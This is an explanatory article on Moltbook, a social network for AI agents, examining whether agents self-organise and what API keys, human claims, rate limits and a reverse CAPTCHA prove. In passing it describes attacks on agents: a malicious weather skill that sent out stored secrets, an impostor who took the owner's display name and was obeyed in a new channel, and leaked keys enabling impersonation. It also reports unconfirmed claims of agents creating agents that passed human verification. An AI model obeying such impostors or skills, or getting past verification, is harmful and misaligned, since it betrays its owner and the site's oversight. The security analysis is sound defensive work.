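# AI agent social networks: whether agents organise themselves, and what API keys and human vouching prevent

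## What is a social network for AI agents, and what would count as self-organisation?

A social network for AI agents is a website where computer programs post, comment and vote, while people mostly read. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an analysis of one such site, defines an AI agent as a program that runs on a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) and can take goal-directed actions "rather than only respond to prompts". For example, an agent can look up flights, book one and add it to the user's calendar, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about them.

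The best-known social network for AI agents is Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026 and Meta bought six weeks later. Within days of the launch, its agents appeared to have founded a religion, declared a republic and proposed a private language. People still disagree about whether the agents did this among themselves or on somebody's orders. The answer also affects how much a site gains by requiring a secret key from each agent and a human to vouch for it.

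### How Moltbook works

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, hence the name Moltbook. The German broadcaster DW reports that it can run on the user's own device and connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal. An outside language model, often Claude, generates its text and decisions. According to Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, the assistant can manage calendars, browse the web, shop, read files, write emails and send WhatsApp messages. The owner, the person on record as responsible for the agent, can shape how it behaves in a file named SOUL.md. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* compares this file to an ordinary prompt with a few lines on how the agent should behave.

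Agents gain further abilities through "skills", which are bundles of written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. Willison (2026) explains in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that Moltbook is itself installed as a skill. The owner sends the agent a link to a file on Moltbook's server containing the commands for registering an account, reading, posting, commenting and opening new forums. The owner then claims the agent with a public post on X.

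The site an agent joins is close to a copy of Reddit. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes how it works. An agent writes a post in a "submolt", a forum on one topic such as m/gaming. Other agents vote the post up or down and comment on it or on one another's comments, so each discussion branches. An author accumulates "karma" from other agents' approval. The feed can rank posts by a score based on votes, and an agent can subscribe to submolts and follow other agents. Every new agent joins the same five submolts by default.

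OpenClaw has a timer, the heartbeat, that wakes the agent at intervals to check a list of tasks, so it can visit the site and post while its owner sleeps. The instruction that Willison reproduces is to fetch a file from moltbook.com and follow it if four hours or more have passed since the agent's last visit. (Schlicht has spoken of visits about every half hour.) But this means that every agent on the site can receive instructions from one file on one server. Willison worried about security, because someone could hack the site or its owner could become dishonest. The file also matters for anyone looking for self-organisation, because whoever edits it can change what thousands of agents do within the same few hours, without any agent having influenced another.

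### The first week and after

Willison's 30 January screenshot of the home page shows 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. Three days later the site claimed 1.5 million agents, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, which lists more than 124,000 posts in nearly 15,000 forums, or about one post for every twelve accounts. Most accounts had neither posted nor commented by 6 October. De Marzo and colleagues found only 184,909 that had, and they cite an exposed database that tied the 1.5 million registrations to roughly 17,000 people.

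Early reactions differed widely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the activity on the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent", and Elon Musk replied that it was the very early stage of "the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI outgrows human intelligence and control. Willison found the site fascinating but called much of its content "science fiction slop". Business Today (2026) reported that *MIT Technology Review* later found that a human posing as a bot had written a post Karpathy had shared, which called for private spaces where humans could not listen. The magazine described even the posts that bots did write as "more puppetry than autonomy", as quoted in *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026).

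Karpathy was more cautious than the headlines suggested. Ma reports that in those same days Karpathy doubted a coordinated "skynet" was coming and was more certain of a "computer security nightmare at scale". Fortune (2026) reports that he later called the network "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run such software on their computers.

Part of the disagreement is over what "direction" means. One expert in the magazine's article held that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". This is right about how agents get onto the site, but as a description of each post it is hard to reconcile with the heartbeat. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that cases range from an owner saying "post about whatever you want", through an owner setting a topic, to an owner supplying the text word for word. He adds that comments arrived too fast for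 humans to have typed them all, though this doesn't show how much the owners had decided in advance through their instructions.

Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta said on 10 March it had agreed to buy Moltbook and would bring its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI had already hired Steinberger. The number of active agents had also fallen by then. De Marzo and colleagues counted a peak of nearly 124,000 a week during the launch, followed by a fall of more than a factor of ten. By early October the site still received roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of new active agents. Moltbook in late 2026 is smaller and steadier than it was when it made headlines in February, and most of its archive dates from after those headlines.

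Moltbook followed earlier projects, but none was as large or as open. Platformer mentions Smallville, a 2023 project in which Stanford and Google researchers put 25 agents in a simulated town, and Act I, a 2024 project that let bots interact with people and each other. MoltMatch, a sister site for dating, appeared in February 2026. Its agents create profiles and screen matches for their owners, and at least one owner learned of his profile only after his agent had created it.

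### Three grades of evidence

Agents coordinate when their actions depend on one another and fit together. This coordination is self-organisation if it arises from the agents reacting to one another, with nobody directing them. A flock of starlings turning together is self-organised, unlike a marching band, which follows directions. *Let There Be Claws* examines whether Moltbook's structures come from "decentralised interaction, or from central promotion and external coordination".

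Many people would add the possibility that the site is simply chaotic, in the everyday sense of disorderly and hard to predict rather than the mathematical sense, in which a system follows fixed rules but tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. Disorder does not show that agents act on their own, because seventeen thousand owners, each with their own purpose, could produce plenty of it.

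Four ordinary explanations compete with self-organisation whenever agents seem to act together:

- One operator, meaning whoever in fact directs the agents, runs many accounts.
- The agents share an underlying model, so they respond alike to like situations.
- They have the same instructions, from similar SOUL.md files or from the skill and heartbeat files that Moltbook hands to everyone.
- They read the same feed, so they react to the same posts at about the same time.

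Group statistics that resemble human ones are the easiest evidence of self-organisation to collect, and the weakest. De Marzo and colleagues gathered over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from Moltbook, excluded the posts that spam bots had flooded, and compared the rest with published findings on Reddit and Twitter. Attention on Moltbook is unevenly spread, as it is among people, but somewhat less so than on Reddit. Among Moltbook posts with at least 100 comments, the share with *x* comments falls roughly as *x*^−2.22, so posts with twice as many comments are about 4.7 times rarer. On Reddit the exponent is between −1.7 and −1.9, which makes them 3.2 to 3.7 times rarer. Interest in a post also fades much as it does on Twitter, with the percentage growth in comments falling roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age.

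Moltbook differs from the human pattern in how upvotes grow with the size of a discussion. On Reddit, upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments, but on Moltbook they grow as that number to the power 0.79, so ten times the comments bring only about six times the upvotes. The difference remained after every check that De Marzo and colleagues made, including checks for downvotes and the author's standing, but they do not identify its cause.

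Curves like these can arise even if agents do not respond to what others write. A feed that ranks posts by score will by itself make popular posts more popular, and an operator with a thousand accounts will make activity lopsided. The model's training may also contribute. Astral Codex Ten points out that Reddit is a prime source of training data, so agents in a Reddit-like setting should closely reproduce Reddit's habits. The odd upvote result is only slight evidence against pure imitation, because the text of old threads can teach a model how people reply but very little about when they vote.

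The feed is hard to treat as a rival explanation to self-organisation because agents partly influence each other through it. If agents upvote a post and the ranking then shows it to others, the first agents have affected the later ones, much as ants do by leaving a trail. De Marzo and colleagues take this view and attribute the regularities to agents following majorities and gathering around popular content. That is a limited form of self-organisation, as their data on discussions suggest. Threads get wider as they grow but hardly any deeper. The longest chain of replies in a thread has a median length of three comments, and most agents answer the original post rather than each other.

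Stronger evidence would show that agents change each other's behaviour. This requires comparing agents that read certain posts with similar agents that did not, or comparing the same agent before and after reading them. Resemblance is not enough, because agents running on the same model can write alike with little contact. When Alexander sent his own agent to Moltbook, it ran on the same model as the others and almost at once wrote comments much like theirs. He reasonably took this as a sign that the site's content was not simply made up, but it also shows how little contact the resemblance requires. The many posts about consciousness have a similar explanation. Claude is known to drift towards that subject when two copies of it talk, as Platformer notes, and it does not seem to matter much who the partner is.

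Owners also influence what their agents post. One agent, whose Indonesian owner used it for reminders of the daily prayers, answered a post about changing models with an Islamic perspective. A researcher who saw only the thread might attribute that perspective to the conversation, when it came from the agent's work for its owner. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), a study of whether Moltbook's agents socialise, assumes that "there are no human users in the interaction loop". That assumption isn't safe, because some posts in the first week were faked.

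The most demanding evidence of self-organisation is joint action towards a shared aim, in which agents take on different parts of a task, adjust to what the others have done and produce something that none of them was producing alone. The religion "Crustafarianism", the favourite example from the first week, does not meet this standard. One user said that his agent had started it while he slept, but Pursuit suspects substantial human involvement because the religion was so structured and viral. Even if the user is right, an agent that opens a forum and builds a website has acted alone, and evidence of joint action would have to come from what the other agents did next. A forum where agents report Moltbook's bugs is closer to joint action, although the agents may only be working in parallel.

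In his second essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander sets aside whether agents "really" mean what they write and asks about causes and effects in the world. For example, if an agent complains about its work on a cryptocurrency site, does that site exist? For joint action, the equivalent question is whether the agents did anything that required more than one of them. A shared model and a shared feed explain less at this grade, because they make agents alike and a division of labour needs them to differ. A single operator remains a strong alternative explanation, since anyone can assign roles to a dozen accounts.

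### One slogan, a hundred agents

Suppose that a hundred agents post the same slogan on the same day. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Timing | Ownership | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | A burst, or suspiciously even gaps | One owner, or a few | Few, or only among the same accounts |
| Same model | Scattered, with no clear start | Many owners, one model | None needed; wording varies |
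| Same instructions | Starts after someone edits a shared file; spreads over one heartbeat interval | Many owners, several models | None needed; wording nearly identical |
| Same feed | Starts when one post reaches the top; fades as it sinks | Many owners | Cluster under that one post |
| Agents influencing one another | Slow at first, then faster | Many owners | Later posters have read or answered earlier ones |

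The heartbeat helps researchers judge from timing whether a slogan spread between agents or came from a script. If each agent visits every four hours, a slogan waits two hours on average before a given agent sees it, and a chain of five agents typically takes about ten hours. Some links will be quicker when there are many readers, but a hundred posts within one minute look like a script. Gradual spread is weaker evidence that the agents acted on their own, because an operator who knows what researchers look for can add random delays and have the accounts reply to each other.

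Even the last row of the table provides only the middle grade of evidence, because repeating a slogan is copying. Joint action would require some agents to draft the slogan, others to translate it or gather support for it, and all of them to change their approach when it failed to catch on.

An outsider can also check some columns more easily than others. Moltbook's public data, which De Marzo and colleagues collected, include replies and the times of posts. The data do not establish who directs an account, and De Marzo and colleagues concede that they cannot fully verify how autonomous the agents are. The ownership column best distinguishes one operator from many, but its accuracy depends on the site's own record of who is behind each agent.

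## What do an API key and a human sponsor prove about an account?

Moltbook's record of who is behind each agent begins with the registration and claim that Willison described. Step by step, they work like this:

1. The agent asks Moltbook's server for an account. This takes a single request, and the server demands no login or other credential first, according to Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*.
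2. The server issues an API key, a claim link and a short code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by a cloud-security company, prints one agent's record, in which the code is "claw-8RQT".
3. The agent stores the key and passes the claim link to its owner.
4. The owner confirms an email address and publishes a post from an X account. The code presumably lets the server match the post to the right agent.
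5. From then on, the agent sends its key with every post, comment and vote.

Moltbook soon added limits on how much each account can do, and then a puzzle that an account must solve before its posts appear.

| Check | What passing it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The sender holds the secret that the server issued to this account | Whether the sender is the agent, a person, a simple script or a thief |
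| Human claim | Someone was able to post from a particular X account on one occasion | Whether the owner is a distinct person, directs the agent or ever looks at it again |
| Rate limit | This account has stayed under a cap | How many other accounts the same operator runs |
| Reverse CAPTCHA | The sender solved a garbled sum within five minutes, probably with a language model | Who wrote the post |

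### Whoever holds the key is the agent

Moltbook's server looks up the API key that arrives with a request and treats the request as coming from the agent the key belongs to, whoever sent it. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of who an account is from what it is. A valid key helps answer only the first question, because a human, a script and an autonomous agent can all hold the same key.

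As long as the API key stays secret, strangers cannot post under the agent's name, so readers can assume that this week's posts come from the same source as last week's.

But agents are bad at keeping their keys secret, because they store them on a computer and constantly read text by strangers, some of whom want to steal them. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a popular post warning of a skill that posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored secrets to an outside server. The site can also leak keys. In the first week, an exposed database revealed those of every registered agent. An attacker with such a key could "fully impersonate" the agent, according to Wiz. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) concludes that an account might belong to a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a script or a human.

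A person could pose as an agent without stealing a key. Reece Rogers, a journalist at *Wired*, did it in the first week by copying the commands that Moltbook gives to agents, which are ordinary web requests that anyone can type into a terminal. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* reports that Rogers found this fairly easy with help from ChatGPT. His credentials were valid, and the server did not test whether a person or an agent was using them.

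### What the owner's post on X shows

Vouching usually works because the person who vouches has something to lose. A club member who brings a troublesome guest, for example, may not be allowed to bring another. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook's version of vouching is a rule of one agent per human, enforced through X accounts. In practice, this limits each X account to one agent.

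Moltbook also gets little information from the X account. Its privacy policy, as summarised in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), lists only a username, display name, profile picture and email address. None of these shows whether the same person has other X accounts, and people can buy more. To show that each agent has a different person behind it, Moltbook would need something like a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is one distinct human.

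Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, of which only eight had more than one agent. This doesn't support their conclusion that there are "no bot farms" on Moltbook. If the site allows only one agent per X account, the data will show one agent per account even if a single operator has five hundred accounts.

Their description of the accounts gives more reason for doubt. The median account had no followers, and 71% had neither a profile picture nor a bio. Many could be throwaways that someone opened just to make the claim. The owners could still be real people, since a cautious person might well want to keep an AI agent's posts separate from their main account. The figures may also be partly wrong. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 98.8% of the accounts had the default picture, which would mean that more than a quarter of owners wrote a bio but never added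 a photo. This seems unlikely, and Moltbook may have failed to store the pictures properly.

An ownership record can reveal little about who controls an agent. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, five researchers at Columbia University ran thirteen agents from one server to see how different settings changed their behaviour. If thirteen different people had claimed these agents, anyone using the ownership record to count independent agents would have counted thirteen, even though one team wrote the instructions for all of them.

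The claim doesn't show that anyone supervises the agent either. The owner makes it once, and no later step requires them to read what the agent writes. The Columbia agents woke about every twenty minutes and ran roughly 400 sessions each in a week. Checking a single agent's work would have meant reading nearly sixty sessions a day.

A human claim may not even prove that a human made it. Wilson and colleagues mention, but do not confirm, online reports that agents have created other agents that passed the verification. This is plausible because OpenClaw can control a web browser, so an agent whose owner is logged in to X could in principle publish the claim post itself.

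### Who the agent takes for its owner

Moltbook uses the claim to identify an agent's owner, but the agent has to decide for itself whose orders to follow. Those orders usually arrive through a messaging app, where names are easy to fake.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an impersonation test on Discord. Someone other than the owner of an agent called Ash repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users, then changed their display name to "Chris", the owner's name, and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused because the Discord user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, did not match the owner's. The impostor then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or the mismatch it had found, and it began preparing to do what the impostor asked.

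This was one test of one agent, so it does not show how often such tricks succeed. As a partial remedy, *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in any channel. The software that runs an agent can have the same flaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a case, since fixed, in which people could pass as an authorised user by changing their display name.

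An agent can therefore have a real owner, a valid claim and a secret key, and still be working for somebody else. The site would continue to list the real owner.

### The lobster puzzle

A CAPTCHA is a test that people find easy and programs find hard, such as picking out the traffic lights in a photograph. In February 2026 Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, meant to let programs in and keep people out. When an account submits a post or comment, the server can reply with a short arithmetic problem about lobsters, written with random capitals and punctuation inside the words, so "twelve" might appear as "tW-eL^vE".

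The agent must find two numbers, work out whether to add, subtract, multiply or divide them, and send back the answer to two decimal places. According to Wilson and colleagues, it has five minutes to do this. The post stays hidden until the agent succeeds, and ten failures lead to suspension.

Large language models can read such text without much trouble, but a simple program that looks for digits or whole words finds nothing. Passing is therefore some, but not very strong, evidence that a language model was available. According to the description of *moltbook-verify*, a solver program published on PyPI, people can read the puzzle in seconds, while small models often fail it. The puzzle may exclude some genuine agents and admit the humans it was supposed to stop.

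The time limit is part of the problem. Xu and colleagues argue that a test of this kind can exclude people only if the deadline is much shorter than the time a person needs. At the silent reading speed they cite, 238 words a minute, a person could read nearly 1,200 words in five minutes, and Moltbook's puzzle is a sentence or two long.

Xu and colleagues' alternative gives the sender a dense technical story and a question about it, then two more rounds that make sense only if the sender remembers the earlier ones. Each answer has a deadline that a model can meet but a human reader can't. This would rule out people working by hand and simple scripts that cannot understand the story. They concede that it would not rule out a person whose tools meet the deadline.

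Even a better puzzle wouldn't show whether a person or a model wrote the post, because it tests only what the sender can do. Someone can write every word of a post and have a model solve the puzzle. Rogers already had ChatGPT open, so the puzzle would hardly have slowed him down.

### What "human-verified" covers

On 6 June 2026 Moltbook's home page listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, or about 7%, were "human-verified". The label means only that someone completed the claim for that agent, not that a person has checked its posts or that 206,839 different people completed the claims.

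Chen and colleagues reported more than 2.8 million registered agents in February, and Wilson and colleagues reported over 200,000 verified agents in April. Both numbers had nearly stopped growing by then.

Unclaimed accounts make up 93% of registrations on Moltbook, but they probably don't write most of what appears there. Roughly 185,000 accounts had ever posted or commented by October, fewer than the number of verified agents in June. Of the 108,490 profiles that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to 9 March, at least 106,900 had a linked X account. Most of the agents that take part have probably been claimed, and most of the unclaimed accounts are registrations that nobody followed up.

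It is unclear whether an agent needs an owner. Chen and colleagues write that agents "can optionally link to human operators", but Moltbook's stated rule is that only claimed agents may post. The profiles fit the stated rule better, but they are not conclusive, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted about 12,000 more authors than profiles, and some of those authors may have been unclaimed.

Moltbook's data also use "verified" for individual posts, meaning that the post's author solved the lobster puzzle. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 27.6% of posts were verified and 66.8% were pending in the week after 25 February, when the site's instructions for agents first described the puzzle. The week before, 60.3% had been verified, so some version of the puzzle was probably already running. These labels give no information about owners, and a human-verified agent can have a pending post if it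 gets the puzzle's sum wrong.

### Keeping humans out, keeping spam out and making someone answerable

These checks serve at least three purposes, which people often lump together as "identity". A check that helps with one can be useless for another.

Keeping humans out is a purpose specific to Moltbook, and it is the one its checks serve worst. Humans can use an API key too, the puzzle is easy to pass, and claiming an account requires a human. Even a perfect barrier would not achieve much, because an owner can dictate a post to a real agent. None of these checks records where the words and decisions came from, which researchers need to know to tell whether agents organise themselves.

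A site can reduce spam without knowing what is behind an account, but it needs to make accounts harder to get and limit what each one can do. The most an operator can publish in a day is the number of accounts they run multiplied by the daily cap on each. On 31 January, Moltbook capped each account at 100 comments a day, with at least 20 seconds between comments. Under that cap, an operator with a thousand accounts can post 100,000 comments a day.

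Moltbook's later limits on new agents leave the same loophole. Since 8 February, it has allowed each new agent three posts, 20 comments and one new community in its first 24 hours, but a thousand new agents could still post 20,000 comments on their first day. The cap on posts also seems not to have been fully enforced, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that new agents averaged 3.57 posts on their first day after it took effect.

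Rate limits therefore depend on something else to keep the number of accounts down. The site had very little to do this at launch. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined it, told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes. If only claimed agents can post, adding more of them is harder because each one needs another X account. This can limit their number even if nobody finds out who the owners are.

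Making someone answerable is harder because it requires knowing who the owner is. Suppose an agent publishes a false accusation that ruins a small business. One post is enough to do this, so neither a rate limit nor the puzzle helps. The key shows which account posted it. The claim leads to an X account, which may have no followers, picture or bio, and to an email address that Moltbook could write to.

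The owner might reply that someone else had taken over the agent. Tran warns that an operator with a fleet of agents can deny owning them. After the leak of January 2026, an honest owner could have given the same answer, and Moltbook's ownership record would not have shown which of them was lying.

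## How much of the activity was agents acting on their own?

Moltbook's ownership records can't show who decided what an agent would post, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to infer this from when posts were made. Li collected 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments by 22,020 agents from the site's first ten days. In the abstract, Li concludes that the viral stories about conscious, religious and hostile agents were "overwhelmingly human-driven". People probably started some of these stories, but Li's method can't show that they started most of them, and it gives no reliable figure for the whole site.

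### How the timing test works

If a heartbeat timer wakes an agent every four hours, the agent should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore measured how unevenly each agent posted, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap. Dividing by the mean allows a fair comparison between agents that post hourly and agents that post daily.

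Suppose one agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, and another's are 0.2, 0.3, 12, 0.5 and 7 hours. Both sets average 4 hours. The first agent's gaps have a standard deviation of 0.63 hours, so its coefficient of variation is 0.63 / 4, or 0.16. The second agent's gaps have a standard deviation of 4.76 hours, giving a coefficient of 1.19. Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence.

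Li released a first version on 7 February and a second on 12 February. The second version covers fourteen days and 226,938 posts, and an agent needs at least five posts to be classified, up from three.

| Timing | Coefficient | 7 February version (7,807 agents) | 12 February version (9,838 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Below 0.5 | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1 | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Irregular | Above 1 | 36.8% | 54.8% |

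These shares cover only agents that posted often enough to classify, which excludes about 65% of agents in the first version and 82% in the second. They also count agents rather than posts. In the second version, regular agents posted a median of 11.3 times a day and irregular ones 5.0 times, so regular agents probably wrote more than 15.3% of the posts.

Li attributes the change between versions to the longer period and to leaving comments out of the calculation. The higher minimum probably matters too. An agent with three posts has only two gaps, and the coefficient of two gaps, calculated as in the example, cannot exceed 1 however uneven they are (1.41 with another common formula for the standard deviation). Agents with very few posts therefore tend to look regular. The first version had 2,069 regular agents, while the second has only 629 for the same early period.

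### Where the viral themes came from

Li then searched by keyword for the earliest post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and checked the timing of posts by the agent that wrote it.

| Theme | Earliest post | Timing of the agent that wrote it | Fall in the theme's share of posts after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
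| Cryptocurrency | 29 January | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Not stated | Too few posts to classify | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not stated | Too few posts to classify | 1.6-fold |

Three of the six themes began with an agent whose timing was irregular. Even if irregular timing indicates a human, this supports a much weaker claim than "overwhelmingly human-driven".

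Li also stresses that no theme began with a regular agent, but this could easily be chance. Only four of the six agents that started themes had a timing class. If 26.5% of agents are regular, four picked at random would include no regular agent 29% of the time. With the second version's figure of 15.3%, that would happen about half the time.

The search also finds the first post to use a keyword, which may have little to do with the post that made the theme popular. Li's keywords for consciousness include "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Language models are trained and can easily write posts like this, though Li considered it too sophisticated to come from "an untrained system".

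The founding post of Crustafarianism announced that "63 Prophet seats remain", and Li took its absurd humour as a sign of human writing, but a language model could write that too. Platformer mentions that Claude tends to drift towards the subject of consciousness, which could have produced many of the posts about it without any owner asking for them.

In the second version, Li attributes four themes to humans instead of three. The fourth is hostility to humans, included under a new rule that also counts a theme as human-seeded if its share of posts more than halved after the site's shutdown at the end of January. Owners had to reconnect their agents after the shutdown, so Li reasons that themes dependent on people would fade. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%.

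However, five of the six themes pass this test. Topics from an exciting first week tend to fade anyway, and a theme's share also falls when other posts, such as advertising, become more common. Li also applies the rule inconsistently, attributing a nearly fourfold fall in "my human" posts to a disruption to the site's automated suggestions.

People who checked individual posts found better evidence of human involvement. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, who found that several of the most viral screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. These findings, along with the faked post that Karpathy shared, are good reason to distrust the posts that made headlines. They are weaker evidence about the thousands of posts on the same themes that nobody took a screenshot of.

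Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) interpreted the same events in the opposite way. In *Agents in the Wild*, they studied 27,269 agents over nine days and reported that the agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. But the speed doesn't show that this was spontaneous, since a person can use an agent to announce a religion within hours.

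### Did the shutdown confirm the method?

Li had no list of posts known to be human-directed or autonomous, so the main check on the timing classes was a natural experiment. After the database leak, Moltbook closed for about 44 hours and reset every agent's credentials. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of agents overall. Li infers that the agents people were actively running came back first.

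The shutdown itself makes an agent's posting irregular. Suppose an agent has nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours, because the site was closed. The mean gap is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12, so the coefficient of variation is 1.5. This agent would count as irregular on Li's scale, although it posted every four hours while the site was open. It would need 77 four-hour gaps, or nearly thirteen days of posting on schedule, to bring the coefficient below 1. Neither version covers that much time with the site open.

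Every early returner that had posted before the shutdown has this long gap in its record. Many other agents don't, because they stopped posting before the shutdown or joined after it. So the early returners would look more irregular than the rest even if human influence had no effect on timing.

Li could have avoided this by leaving out the long gap or by classifying agents only on their posts from before the shutdown, but doesn't report doing so in either version. In the first, Li calculates the coefficient from all the gaps. In the second, Li removes gaps of less than a second to exclude duplicate submissions. Li also repeats the comparison with 36.9% in the second version, although the figure for irregular agents there is 54.8%.

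Li's dates also don't match a 44-hour closure. Li writes in the methods section that the site closed at 17:35 on 31 January and reopened at 13:25 on 3 February, almost 68 hours later. A 44-hour closure would have ended on 2 February, and Li counts 101 comments from four spam accounts on that day. In *Fast Response or Silence*, a study of replies on Moltbook, Eziz (2026) found a 41.7-hour gap in an archive of the site's comments, which also fits the shorter closure. If the site reopened on 2 February and Li's analysis used the later date, the "first six hours" began a day late.

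A result in the second version fits the idea that the shutdown distorted the classes. When Li classified agents separately in short periods, 9.2% were regular between 30 January and 2 February, 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and 39.3% between 7 and 10 February. The first period probably contains the whole shutdown, but it also covers the weekend of greatest publicity, when more owners may have been playing with their agents, so the shutdown may not explain all of the difference.

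According to Li, the jump to 47.9% happened because agents on a heartbeat resumed posting before human operators returned. This contradicts the claim that human-influenced agents came back first. It is also unclear how agents on a heartbeat could have skipped the reset, since Li writes that it affected every agent.

### The supporting signals

In the first version, Li also checked whether irregular agents showed other signs of manipulation. X accounts with no followers owned 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular. Li had a language model rate posts for features such as advertising and generic wording, and combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.057 for the most regular agents and 0.118 for the most irregular.

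Both differences go in the direction Li expected, but they are small. Timing accounts for about 3% of the variation in the content score. The association with ownership has a Cramér's V of 0.11, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association).

Li argued at this point that if the timing classes reflected only random variation, they should have no systematic relationship with content or owners. In the second version, the relationship with each was very weak (Cramér's V of 0.04) and indistinguishable from chance. The content measure in this comparison was cruder, relying on keywords and similar patterns, so it may have missed a real link. But Li called the absence of a link "informative" and took it as a sign that each signal reflects a different side of human involvement. If the method is supported whether or not there is a link, the comparison can't tell us whether it works.

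### Other reasons for uneven posting

An agent can also look irregular because it decides at each heartbeat whether it has anything worth posting. If it posts on a random share *p* of its visits, its coefficient will be about √(1 − *p*) in the long run. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours and posts half the time therefore scores 0.71, which puts it in the mixed class. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as regular. An agent that sometimes chooses not to post thus looks less autonomous on Li's scale than one that posts every time it wakes.

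Skipping visits at random can't push the coefficient above 1, but closing the owner's laptop can. WBUR (2026) describes OpenClaw's heartbeat as 30 minutes, whereas Li assumes four hours for Moltbook. Suppose an agent posts every half hour for the eight hours a day that its owner's laptop is on. Each day it has sixteen gaps of half an hour and one of sixteen hours, so its coefficient is about 2.6. Li regards anything above 2 as "strongly suggestive of human prompting", even though a pattern like this one can occur without any prompting.

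In *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of Moltbook's agents, Lewis (2026) makes the same objection and adds that an agent's timing may also be irregular because it responds to mentions, hits rate limits or loses power. Lewis concludes that regular timing can establish that an agent acted on its own, but irregular timing is only evidence that a human intervened.

Wilson and colleagues ran their agents at Columbia on a twenty-minute timer, but they restarted some sessions by hand after server trouble or rate limits, occasionally at a faster or slower pace. The researchers were changing the timing without choosing what each post would say.

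In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of their data. Unlike Li, they included comments. They classed 99 of the agents as irregular, with a coefficient well above 0.7. Half of a typical agent's actions came less than four minutes after the previous one, and for many agents the figure was under a minute. They took this as strong evidence of automation. Their interpretation is more convincing for these agents, because few people would keep prompting an agent every few minutes for weeks.

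Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either. Any computer can run a script every four hours, and the script can post an advertisement that its owner wrote in advance. This contradicts Li's argument that faking a heartbeat would take so much effort that automation would no longer be worthwhile. As Lewis says, regular timing can show that a machine sent the posts, but it doesn't show who chose the words. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, uses Li's measure more cautiously, as a sign of "automation-consistent behavior".

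It is also unclear how many agents kept to a four-hour cycle. Eziz measured how closely 220,461 comments clustered at the same point in such a cycle. The result was 0.03 on a scale from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (all comments at the same point), so the comments as a whole had no visible four-hour rhythm that would support Li's assumption. Individual agents may still have kept to a four-hour cycle but started at different times, and Eziz had no record of their heartbeats to check this.

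### Posts that the site asked for

Some posts came from Moltbook's prompting rather than from an owner's orders or an agent's own initiative. The site's skill file suggested topics, such as a task the agent had done that day for "your human", a problem it was stuck on, or life as an agent. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts used "my human" or a similar phrase. Li puts these posts in a separate category, which the second version of the paper calls "platform-scaffolded".

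An outsider could easily mistake the posts in this category for a shared culture. When thousands of agents write affectionately about "my human", they may all have read the same file, or they may have picked up the phrase from each other. Li's counts can't separate these two explanations.

The number of posts that appear to follow the site's suggested topics depends on how one searches for them. Li found only 2,833 posts, or 3.1%, that closely matched those topics. These averaged 73 upvotes, against 18 for other posts, so the suggestions may have influenced what agents read more than what they wrote.

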